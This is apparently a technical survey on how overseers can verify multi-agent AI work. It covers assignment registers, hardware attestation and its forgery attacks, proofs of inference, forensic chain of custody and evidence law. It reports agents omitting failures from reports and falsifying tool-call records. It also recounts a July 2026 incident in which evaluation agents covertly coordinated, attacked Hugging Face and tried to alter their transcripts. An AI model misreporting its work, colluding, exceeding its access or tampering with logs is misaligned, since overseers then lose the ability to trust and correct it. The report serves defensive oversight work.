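Suppose the orchestrator never mentions modules 7, 19, 26 and 31. It sends the overseer proven passes for the other 36 and writes that testing is complete. Every claim is true and every record is genuine, so PCM accepts them all. The orchestrator chooses which records to show, and the overseer can't tell from these records that four are missing. In a real example from *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash recorded four regressions but left them out of its final report.

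To know how many results to expect, the overseer needs a register that the orchestrator can add to but not change:

1. The orchestrator submits its 40 assignments. Each has a number, a module, an exact test command, the version of the code and a deadline.
2. Whoever keeps the register signs the list and obtains an outside timestamp before any subagent starts.
3. The harness starts a subagent only for a registered number.
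4. The executor sends each result to the register. At the deadline, the register marks any assignment without a result as unfinished.
5. A program counts the outcomes and compares them with the orchestrator's report.

If P is the number of passes, F the number of failures and N the number of assignments with no result, then

P + F + N = 40

In the payments run, P is 36, F is 3 and N is 1. If someone withholds the record of module 7's failure, F falls to 2 and N rises to 2, but P stays at 36, so hiding a failure can't make the report that all 40 modules passed look true. To raise P, the orchestrator would need a false pass that the evidence checks don't catch.

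PCM alone can't supply this count, because none of its four claim types states that a test failed. An operator could reasonably demand less evidence for failures than for passes. In *AgentSWE*, all nine reports that the records failed to support were claims of completed work, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion.

*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) tests advance registration on a related problem, an evaluator who might publish only an experiment's favourable runs. Zhu and Chang signed a list of 30 simulated sales negotiations between AI agents and obtained an outside timestamp for it before the first negotiation began. All 30 produced a signed record, 24 with an accepted offer and six with a rejected one. Zhu and Chang then withheld the last record. The other 29 still formed a valid hash chain, but the software compared them with the list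 and returned "inconclusive" instead of a pass. Registration and receipts together took 0.43 milliseconds per negotiation, about 0.02% of the model's running time, and 9.9 KB of storage.

This was a small test with a single missing record, and one operator held all the keys. It shows that the method adds little overhead and that the comparison works, but not that the method would withstand an operator who wanted to cheat.

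*When the Consumer Is an Agent* put deadlines through a more demanding test. An operator specified the required result before the agent received its task, and a separate program checked the system every three seconds until a 30-second deadline. The program returned "fulfilled", "violated" or, if it couldn't read enough of the system's state, "not determined". An agent's report of completion was accepted only if the program returned "fulfilled". Of 112 file transfers, 109 ended in an accepted completion, and later observations contradicted none of them. The other three were explicitly marked as unverified. Extra attempts raised spending by 5 to 17% on the two models with billing data.

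A single check when the agent reports would not have been enough. In the deletion tasks, such a check accepted 9 of the 16 deletions that missed their deadline.

The same system also keeps a record of failed attempts. In 82 of the 112 transfers, the first attempt missed its deadline and a later one succeeded, but the original "violated" verdict stayed in the record. The payments register must keep failed attempts too. Otherwise, the orchestrator could repeat an unreliable test of module 7 until it passed and show the overseer only the last attempt.

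### Unregistered work and weak tests

A register covers only the work entered in it. An orchestrator could secretly test all 40 modules, find out which ones fail and register only the other 36. The overseer can catch this by comparing the register with the list of modules in the program's source code. The overseer would find it harder to notice if the orchestrator registered all 40 but picked easier tests for modules 7, 19 and 31. Zhu and Chang acknowledge that their method can't detect work outside the register, and every pass comes with a warning that it applies only to registered work.

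A harness that refuses to start unregistered subagents makes secret rehearsals harder, as long as the operator is honest. A ledger of all model traffic gives the overseer another way to find these rehearsals, because even an unregistered subagent has to call a model. Subagents may pass work to other agents, so those assignments need records too. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) builds a signed record of every such handover for groups of agents that have no orchestrator. An auditing program that used these records detected 98% of attacks and identified the agent responsible, assuming that malicious agents did not work together.

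Even a registered test that provably passed may have checked very little. PCM refuses claims about commands such as "pytest || true", which reports success even when the tests fail. But some ordinary test commands accept options that skip every test and still report success, and an agent may be able to edit the configuration file that decides which tests run. Ghosh therefore tells receivers to accept only commands they already know. In the payments example, the overseer could approve the 40 commands in the register before the run, which is less work than reading 40 transcripts afterwards.

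An approved command can still run a test that misses the problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that rebuilt a plugin and tested whether it would start. The test used a stand-in for the real program and passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. If an executor had run that test under an approved command, PCM would have marked the pass as proven.

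## Proving which program and model ran

A record of an approved test command is of little use to the overseer if the machine ran something else under that name. An operator who controls the executor could replace the test program with one that always prints "passed", or run the subagents on a cheaper model than the customer paid for. The log entries would look the same and the signatures would still be valid. To rule this out, the overseer needs evidence that a particular program or model produced the recorded output from a particular input.

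Evidence of which program and model ran can come from the hardware, from a mathematical proof, from someone who repeats the computation, or from a proof that a named web service sent the reply. Checking an agent usually requires more than one of these, because its model and tools run in different places.

### An identity document for each agent

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, propose a way to combine such proofs. They divide an agent into a core, which is the language model, and a set of tools. They assume that the host, meaning whoever runs the agent's software, may swap models, alter inputs or invent outputs. Their framework, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), works as follows:

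1. An Agent Identity Document lists the model, the tools and the kind of proof to demand for each. The document's hash serves as the agent's identity.
2. During the run, the host collects a proof for every model reply and tool result.
3. The overseer's software checks each proof by the method that the document names.
4. The software also checks that the pieces fit together, for example that the model received the result the tool returned.

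Subagent 7's document might name its model and the hash of the genuine test program. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combination is secure against any attacker whom every single proof withstands:

Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tool n)

Each Adv is the set of attackers that proof holds against. A host that can forge the proof for the test program can therefore fake a test result, no matter how strong the proof for the model is.

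### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the software of the machine's owner. It could prove that the genuine test program ran:

1. The operator starts a virtual machine containing the test program inside the TEE. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the operator never receives.
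2. The processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed statement is the attestation.
4. The overseer checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the genuine software.

The test program also must sign its result with a key that never leaves the TEE, or the overseer can't tell its output from anyone else's. The measurement covers only what the machine loads at the start, so the loaded software must check anything it fetches later, such as a model's weights. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of a TEE, adds that an attestation does not show that the code is correct.

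Large models can now run with attestation with little loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, where the customer receives one attestation from the Intel processor and another from the GPUs. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with standard settings. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), attestation does not yet cover the software that manages the links between GPUs, or its routing tables.

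The main weakness is that several teams have forged attestations on current servers. Server processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between the processor and its memory and monitors the traffic. From the repeated ciphertexts they recovered an Intel attestation key, which let them sign any statement. They also passed Nvidia's check with another computer's attestation while running the work without any protection. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts that an attack called WireTap had forged attestations on older Intel hardware a month earlier.

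De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost of parts to $159 in *DDRop*. Their device drops writes to memory, so the old contents remain and still decrypt correctly. On Intel machines, this let them give a rogue virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. An attacker could similarly give a test program that always prints "passed" the measurement of the genuine program.

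XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack of the same name that can forge valid attestation reports on AMD servers. The attack needs no device on the memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must control the server's BIOS and its hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, and needs a device such as a graphics card. AMD has issued processor firmware against Mior and planned to give server makers a further update in December.

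An operator that owns its servers has all the access these attacks require, and Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what they protect against. Attestation is better evidence if the operator rents machines from a cloud company that has no reason to help it cheat. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, and some services now check a machine's location before trusting it. Location also matters because attackers can divert connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that this can make a customer verify a genuine server but send data to a compromised one. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

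### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on hardware at all. It shows that

y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the model's computation, W its weights, x the prompt, r the random seed and y the reply. The steps are these:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a hash that fixes them.
2. The provider runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs exact arithmetic.
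3. The prover turns every step of the run into equations and compresses them into a proof.
4. The overseer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt, the seed and the reply, without needing the weights.

Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. Grigor and colleagues judged in December 2025 that such proofs could handle only models about the size of GPT-2, which is no longer true. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Across the models tested, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation, and proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language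 models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. Across published systems, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

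If each of the 40 subagents made a single 4,096-token request, Sable's proofs would cost about $2.56 and take an hour on one GPU. Real subagents make many requests, and the later ones contain most of the earlier conversation. A coding agent's transcript can run to tens of thousands of tokens, but Solberg's longest test had 16,384 and FlashProve works on windows of 1,024.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, which would not show that the model generated subagent 7's whole report. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. Sable's proof covers the entire reply, including where it stops, but takes up 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens and would gradually leak secret weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, so a company could use it for a closed model.

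Both proofs apply to the whole-number version of the model, so the provider has to serve that version to customers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, although two other converted models lost at most 1.7 points on standard benchmarks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) avoids most of the computation by revealing only the values along a path through the network. This gives a weaker guarantee, but it commits to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof.

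A model can also run correctly and still output a false statement, as Basu points out. A proof that subagent 7's model wrote "module 7: PASS" does not show whether the test ran or passed. That would require a separate proof for the test program, which someone would first have to rewrite as equations.

### Re-execution

For a test program, it is usually easier to run it again. The overseer, or another party the overseer trusts, reruns the recorded program on the recorded inputs and compares the outputs. A different output exposes a false record without any special hardware. If the overseer trusts nobody in particular, several parties can each repeat the run and accept the majority result, which multiplies the computation by the number of parties. To reduce computation, one party can run the program and others can repeat it only if they suspect a false result. This requires at least one honest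 party to check.

Re-execution is unreliable when an honest repeat can give a different answer. A payments module that fetches a live exchange rate may pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. The overseer can fix this by saving the rate with the other inputs, but a language model can give different answers even when all its inputs are saved. GPUs round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. These rounding differences can change which token the model chooses, and Solberg notes that one changed token changes every token after it.

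An exact whole-number model like Solberg's removes this problem. For ordinary models, the alternative is a comparison that allows small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens, and a checker with the same model recomputes the values and compares them. The method made no errors in the paper's tests, across several types of GPU, and checking was much faster than the original run. But the checker needs the model's weights, so a customer can't use this method on a closed model.

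### Proofs of web sessions

Many agents call a closed model through an API, a web service run by the model's provider. Grigor and colleagues find the other three methods a poor fit for these agents. The provider would have to change its servers to produce attestations or cryptographic proofs, and outsiders can't re-execute a model they don't have. Grigor and colleagues instead propose trusting the provider and checking that the host reports the provider's replies faithfully.

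A saved copy of an ordinary encrypted web session can't prove this. Both ends of the connection hold the same keys, so the host could invent a reply and encrypt it itself. A web proof adds a third party, the notary:

1. The host and the notary open the connection to the model provider together. Each has only part of the keys, so neither can complete the session alone.
2. They jointly encrypt the request and decrypt the reply, but only the host can read them. The provider sees a normal connection.
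3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript.
4. The host gives the transcript to the overseer, with passwords and private prompts blacked out.
5. The overseer checks the notary's signature, the provider's identity, and whether the request and reply have the form that the Agent Identity Document specifies.

A simpler option is a TEE proxy, a relay inside a TEE that attests to the messages it passes on. It is faster, but it reads every message, so anyone who breaks into the TEE can read them too. Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data such as prices. The table gives their average time per message in seconds, for requests of 500 bytes and replies of 1 KB.

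| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The models are old, but the added time should still be a fair guide because it depends on the length of the transcript and hardly at all on the model. Grigor and colleagues summarise the overhead as typically below three times a direct call, but four of the five models had exceeded that by the 32nd message because every request repeats the conversation so far. Their own notary accepted at most 64 KB in each direction per session, or roughly 16,000 tokens of English text. A subagent that reads a large module could easily exceed this limit. Summarising older messages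 would help, but it would change what the model sees.

The researchers also built a trading agent that uses both methods. It fetches market data through a TEE proxy and uses a web proof for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which makes the trading decisions. Each decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through a TEE proxy. Such delays matter little for an agent that trades occasionally or for a test run that lasts minutes.

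A web proof can't be trusted if someone steals the notary's signing key or the notary colludes with the host. Splitting the notary's role among several organisations or running it in a TEE reduces this risk, though the TEE added 12% to the total time. Even an honest notary can show only that the provider's server sent the reply. If the provider substitutes a cheaper model, the web proof is still valid, and the customer would need something like FlashProve to detect the change.

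### Wrong inputs and ignored results

A valid proof that the genuine test program ran on module 17 and printed "passed" would show that nobody invented the result. But subagent 17 may still have given the program last month's code, or test data that don't trigger a fault. Recording the code's version with each result, as Ghosh proposes, would expose the old code. To expose the wrong data, the program must also hash the data it receives and sign that hash together with the result. The overseer then needs the correct hash to compare it with, from someone other than the orchestrator.

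A proof that module 7 failed doesn't stop the orchestrator from reporting a pass, so the overseer's software still has to compare the proofs with the report. The host also chooses which proofs to hand over, and VET doesn't check how recent they are. Grigor and colleagues list both problems as open. They also leave agents that work in parallel or in a hierarchy to future work, so VET doesn't yet cover an orchestrator with 40 subagents. The overseer still needs the register of assignments to notice that module 26, for example, has no proof.

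## Chain of custody after the run

The overseer may not need the records of the payments run until months later, when a customer reports that payments are going wrong in module 7. By then the company may have deleted the transcripts, updated the harness and moved the logs between machines. Before relying on the remaining records, the overseer has to find out who has held them and whether anyone has changed them. Forensic investigators answer these questions with a chain of custody, the documented history of who collected, held, copied and changed a piece of evidence.

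### The forensic procedure

Two guides set out the usual practice. NIST SP 800-86, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2006, divides an investigation into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, covers the handling of digital evidence up to the point where analysis begins. For the payments run, the combined procedure would look like this:

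1. **Identify.** The investigator lists every place that may hold relevant data: the harness's log, the subagents' workspaces, the test server, the model provider's records and the orchestrator's report.
2. **Collect.** The investigator starts with whatever will disappear soonest. NIST puts network connections and the contents of memory ahead of files on disk. With agents, any workspace that the harness is about to delete is equally urgent.
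3. **Hash.** The investigator computes a hash of each original before anyone works with it, and keeps the hashes somewhere else.
4. **Copy.** An ordinary backup contains only the files that currently exist. A bit-stream image duplicates the whole disk, including the remains of deleted files. If the copy's hash equals the original's, the two are identical.
5. **Store.** The original goes into storage that nobody involved in the run can write to.
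6. **Document each transfer.** ISO/IEC 27037 asks for an identifier for each item, who had access to it, when, where and why, and any unavoidable change together with the person responsible. An entry might record that a reviewer took copy 2 of the harness log at 10:15 to examine module 7 and returned it at 16:40.
7. **Analyse a copy.** A mistake then can't damage the original, and a second investigator can repeat the work.

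ISO/IEC 27037 also calls for the process to be repeatable, meaning that the same tools give the same result, and reproducible, meaning that different tools do too. An agent's run is usually neither, but the analysis of its record can be both. For example, two investigators who count the failures in the same preserved log should get the same number.

The procedure, like a signature, can't correct an entry that was false when subagent 7 wrote it. The guides also assume that the investigator has no stake in the result, but operators usually collect the evidence about their own agents.

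### What to keep from an agent's run

The table lists what an investigator of the payments run would need and who should keep it.

| What to keep | What it can settle | Who should hold a copy | When it may disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and messages, including the orchestrator's instructions | Whether subagent 7 received the right task | The model provider | On the provider's deletion date |
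| Exact model version and settings | Which model to test again | The model provider | When the provider retires the model |
| Harness version and configuration | Whether the harness dropped or changed anything | The operator, with a hash held by the overseer | At the next update |
| Full tool outputs and exit codes | Whether module 7's test failed | An outside recorder or the test server | When a workspace resets or closes |
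| File changes | Which code each test ran on | A code store that agents can't rewrite | When the harness deletes the workspace |
| Time of every action | Whether the code changed after a pass | An outside recorder | At once, if nobody records it |
| Register of assignments | Whether any result is missing | The overseer | When the operator clears old jobs |

The earliest date in the last column is the deadline, and it often falls on the day of the run. An operator therefore has to copy tool outputs and file changes as they arise. For the remaining items, it must switch off automatic deletion as soon as anyone suspects a problem, which lawyers call a legal hold.

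A model's name is not enough to identify it, because providers sometimes update the model without changing the name. Timestamps can also mislead, because clocks on different machines differ. Suppose the test server's clock runs 90 seconds slow and its log shows module 7 passing at 14:00:00. If a subagent changed the code at 14:00:30 true time, the pass appears to come before the change but actually came a minute after it. The investigator should record how far off each machine's clock was when the records were collected.

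### Machine records in US courts

If the customer sues, a court will want some assurance that the log is genuine. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the log needs only enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims, and the jury can still decide that it isn't. For machine records, a witness can meet this requirement under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process that produced them and showing that it gives accurate results.

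Two additions from 2017 let a written certificate replace that witness:

- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generated, such as a harness's log. A qualified person certifies that the process produces an accurate result.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A qualified person certifies that the copy is authentic, normally by comparing hashes.

In both cases the other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. A company that followed the forensic procedure could easily obtain the certificate for its copy. The certificate for the log itself would be harder to obtain if subagent 7 could write to that log, because an honest expert would hesitate to call the process accurate.

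An AI's own conclusions raise a different problem. Suppose the company offers the orchestrator's report as evidence that all 40 modules passed. If an employee had written the report, it might be excluded under the hearsay rule, which generally bars out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI, since nobody can cross-examine an AI system. An expert who relies on AI output has to show under Rule 702 that it is reliable, but a party could offer the output without an expert, for instance through a Rule 902(13) certificate or a technician who only ran the system.

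The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability test to "machine-generated" evidence that comes without an expert. The rule is not in force and may never be. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and redrafted it. The new text applies only to AI and requires notice to the other side. It also requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

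In June the advisory committee's parent body sent proposed FRE 707 back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

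Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a different solution, proposed by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could sort them with the rules they already use for statements by people. The orchestrator's report would then be admissible only under an exception. The exit code of module 7's test would probably be unaffected, since an ordinary program produced it.

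The committee has also prepared, but not approved, a draft Rule 901(c) on fabricated evidence. According to Baker Botts, if an opponent made a threshold showing that AI fabricated the evidence, the other party would have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft is aimed at deepfakes, but it might also cover a log that an agent had falsified. If it did, operators would have a stronger reason to keep a record that their agents can't access.

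### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, whether or not anyone goes to court. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

- **Article 12** requires that these systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring of the system in use. The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end time of each use, only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data.
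- **Article 19** makes providers, the companies that develop the systems, keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Article 26(6)** puts the same minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

Both retention periods must suit the system's purpose, so they can be longer. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change them. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

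The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Under amendments that EU legislators agreed in May 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The duties would do little to help the overseer of the payments test. Software testing is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the duties probably wouldn't apply. Even where they do, none of the three articles requires hashes, signatures or a copy outside the operator's control. An operator could keep an editable text file for six months and then delete it, although a fault in a payments program can take longer than that to surface. The limit to logs "under their control" may also exclude the logs of subagents that run on another company's machines, because the deployer may never receive them.

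### The July 2026 incident

A recent investigation shows how custody can break down even when the company cooperates. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but some tasks were impossible, and agents looking for ways to cheat found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages.

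In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for the analysis.

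One agent became an orchestrator without anyone appointing it. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the orchestrator.

The agents also had a motive to tamper with their records. Many had got the answer to their task by forbidden means and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in altering the transcripts. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then try to swap the surveillance footage.

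The timetable matters for custody because OpenAI copied some evidence only after the agents had been able to change it.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the server offline, preserves its storage and starts an empty replacement |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board on the replacement |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
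| 13 July | Agents gain administrator access to the replacement server |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the message board and connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 29 July–16 August | The outside investigators work at OpenAI's offices on three visits |

### Gaps in the incident's records

OpenAI chose which transcripts the investigators saw. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested this selection by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

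OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The result was much better, with the investigators tracing 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. They could run this check only because the agents had left a second record of their own communication. A signed register of every run, made before the tests began, would have let the investigators choose the transcripts themselves and confirm that none was missing.

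The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for single actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct those times within the available time and computing budget. The investigators instead searched for moments when an agent saw the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. When they hid a known time and predicted it from its neighbours, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates fell within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These tests favoured stretches with many known times, so the estimates are less reliable near the start and end of a transcript. If the harness had recorded a time for every action, the investigators wouldn't have had to estimate them, and outside timestamps would have protected the recorded times from later changes.

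When an agent's workspace reset, it lost recent transcript entries and the agent's memory returned to an earlier state. One agent found messages on the board that it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, and an unknown number of transcripts also end too early. The loss is small but may not be random, because some agents tried to trigger resets to remove evidence. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, though a successful reset might have erased its own traces. An outside recorder that immediately sent each entry to separate storage would have kept the lost activity and logged the resets.

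OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after agents had regained administrator access to its server, which could have let them edit or delete messages. The investigators saw agents try this without success and thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the archive. However, they had no transcripts from after 13 July, when agents were taking over more of OpenAI's systems. Hashing the archive on 20 July could reveal only changes made after that. To detect earlier changes, OpenAI would have needed a log of every write to the server, stored elsewhere, with outside witnesses countersigning its checkpoints. Such a log would have captured the messages even though OpenAI had not planned for a message board.

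The copy could also have come sooner. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that an internal team saw message-board activity around 26 May and that responders noticed an improvised board again after an alert on 27 June. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance. OpenAI therefore failed at the first step of forensics, identifying the evidence. It then put more evidence at risk during containment by reimaging the compromised machines, which normally overwrites their disks. OpenAI does not mention first making a bit-stream image of each machine, which would have preserved what the agents left there.

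An earlier part of the record survived but did not reach the investigators. OpenAI reports that it preserved the storage of the server it took offline on 5 July. The investigators learned that the switch to a new server had erased the board's messages, and they received only one transcript from before the switch. These accounts can both be true, since the new server started empty while the old storage was kept elsewhere. But the investigators saw no board activity from 26 June to 6 July and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing. With a custody record listing every preserved item, they would have known what to ask for.

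Much of the investigation's completeness depends on similar assurances. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. OpenAI also set the dates in scope and ran the searches, and the investigators could request data but not retrieve it. They also could not question the research model that drove the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. If a party outside OpenAI had received a hash of each transcript as the run ended, the investigators could have checked for themselves that nobody had cut anything. They would also have needed supervised access to the preserved model to repeat parts of the run.

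Hugging Face's records provide some independent support. OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Hugging Face's evidence also included OpenAI's server name and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. These matches confirm that the two companies were examining the same attack, but they don't confirm what the agents wrote to one another beforehand.

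### Two accounts of whether the logs were intact

Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. AI agents did most of the reading and had missed some of the known cases.

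OpenAI's account is more reassuring. OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, but reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The investigators also found no agent that had managed to change an earlier entry.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on entries that were false from the start. The investigators found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, which were not the local copies that agents could edit in their workspaces. Both accounts can be correct only if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log, in which case OpenAI could have given the investigators both versions to compare. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before they published, so they did not address the discrepancy. Their finding is better supported because they identified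 at least 96 affected transcripts, while OpenAI gives neither a count nor a method for its claim.

To catch these false entries, OpenAI would have needed an independent record of the commands that actually ran. The recorder would have to be on a different machine, because some agents had gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. In court, an expert could truthfully certify a copy of these transcripts under Rule 902(14), because its hash would match the original's. A certificate under Rule 902(13) would be much harder to justify, because the expert would have to vouch for the accuracy of the process that recorded the false entries.

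## Collusion among agents, recorders and operators

An independent record of the commands would have exposed the false entries in OpenAI's transcripts only if nobody who kept that record was helping the agents. Every method of checking likewise requires at least one party to the record to be honest and independent. PeerReview needs an honest witness for every dishonest machine, a transparency log needs an honest witness that its readers share, and a web proof needs a notary that isn't working with the host. Dai and colleagues assume that their ledger's operator is honest. A cryptographic proof can show what a model computed even if no party is honest, but it can't show whether the prompt contained the real test output.

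A party is honest if it doesn't knowingly help falsify the record, and independent if it doesn't go wrong for the same reasons as the others. A recorder can be honest without being independent. For example, three honest recorders with the same software fault will all log the same false result.

### Who could collude

In the payments run, five combinations of parties could hide the failure of module 7.

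| Who works together | How they hide the failure | Checks that still pass | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 7 and the orchestrator | Subagent 7 reports a pass and the orchestrator repeats it | Signatures, and any comparison of messages sent and received | The exit code in an outside recorder's log |
| Subagent 7 and its recorder | The recorder logs a passing exit code | The hash chain, the signature and PCM's verdict of "proven" | The test server's own log, or a rerun |
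| A log and its witnesses | They sign a separate version of the log for the customer | Inclusion and consistency proofs | An honest witness, or readers who compare checkpoints |
| An operator who controls the agents, recorder, signer and log | The operator invents a whole run with 40 passes | Every check that uses only the operator's records | Another company's copy, or a rerun |
| An AI reviewer and the agents it reviews | The reviewer approves the report although the records show the failure | Every check on the records themselves | A program that counts the results, or a human reader |

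One company can host an agent, record its actions and keep the log, so an operator can produce the effect of collusion without conspiring with anyone. The overseer may then count three confirmations that all come from the same company.

Financial auditors also face collusion. Willoughby, in *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud*, warns that it can make false evidence look persuasive. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that agreement among agents doesn't rule out coordination.

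One of Anthropic's multi-agent experiments shows how much cross-checking depends on having only one liar. An agent had to choose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The simple rule of ignoring any scout that two others contradict would identify the liar. But if two scouts told the same lie, that rule could exclude an honest scout instead.

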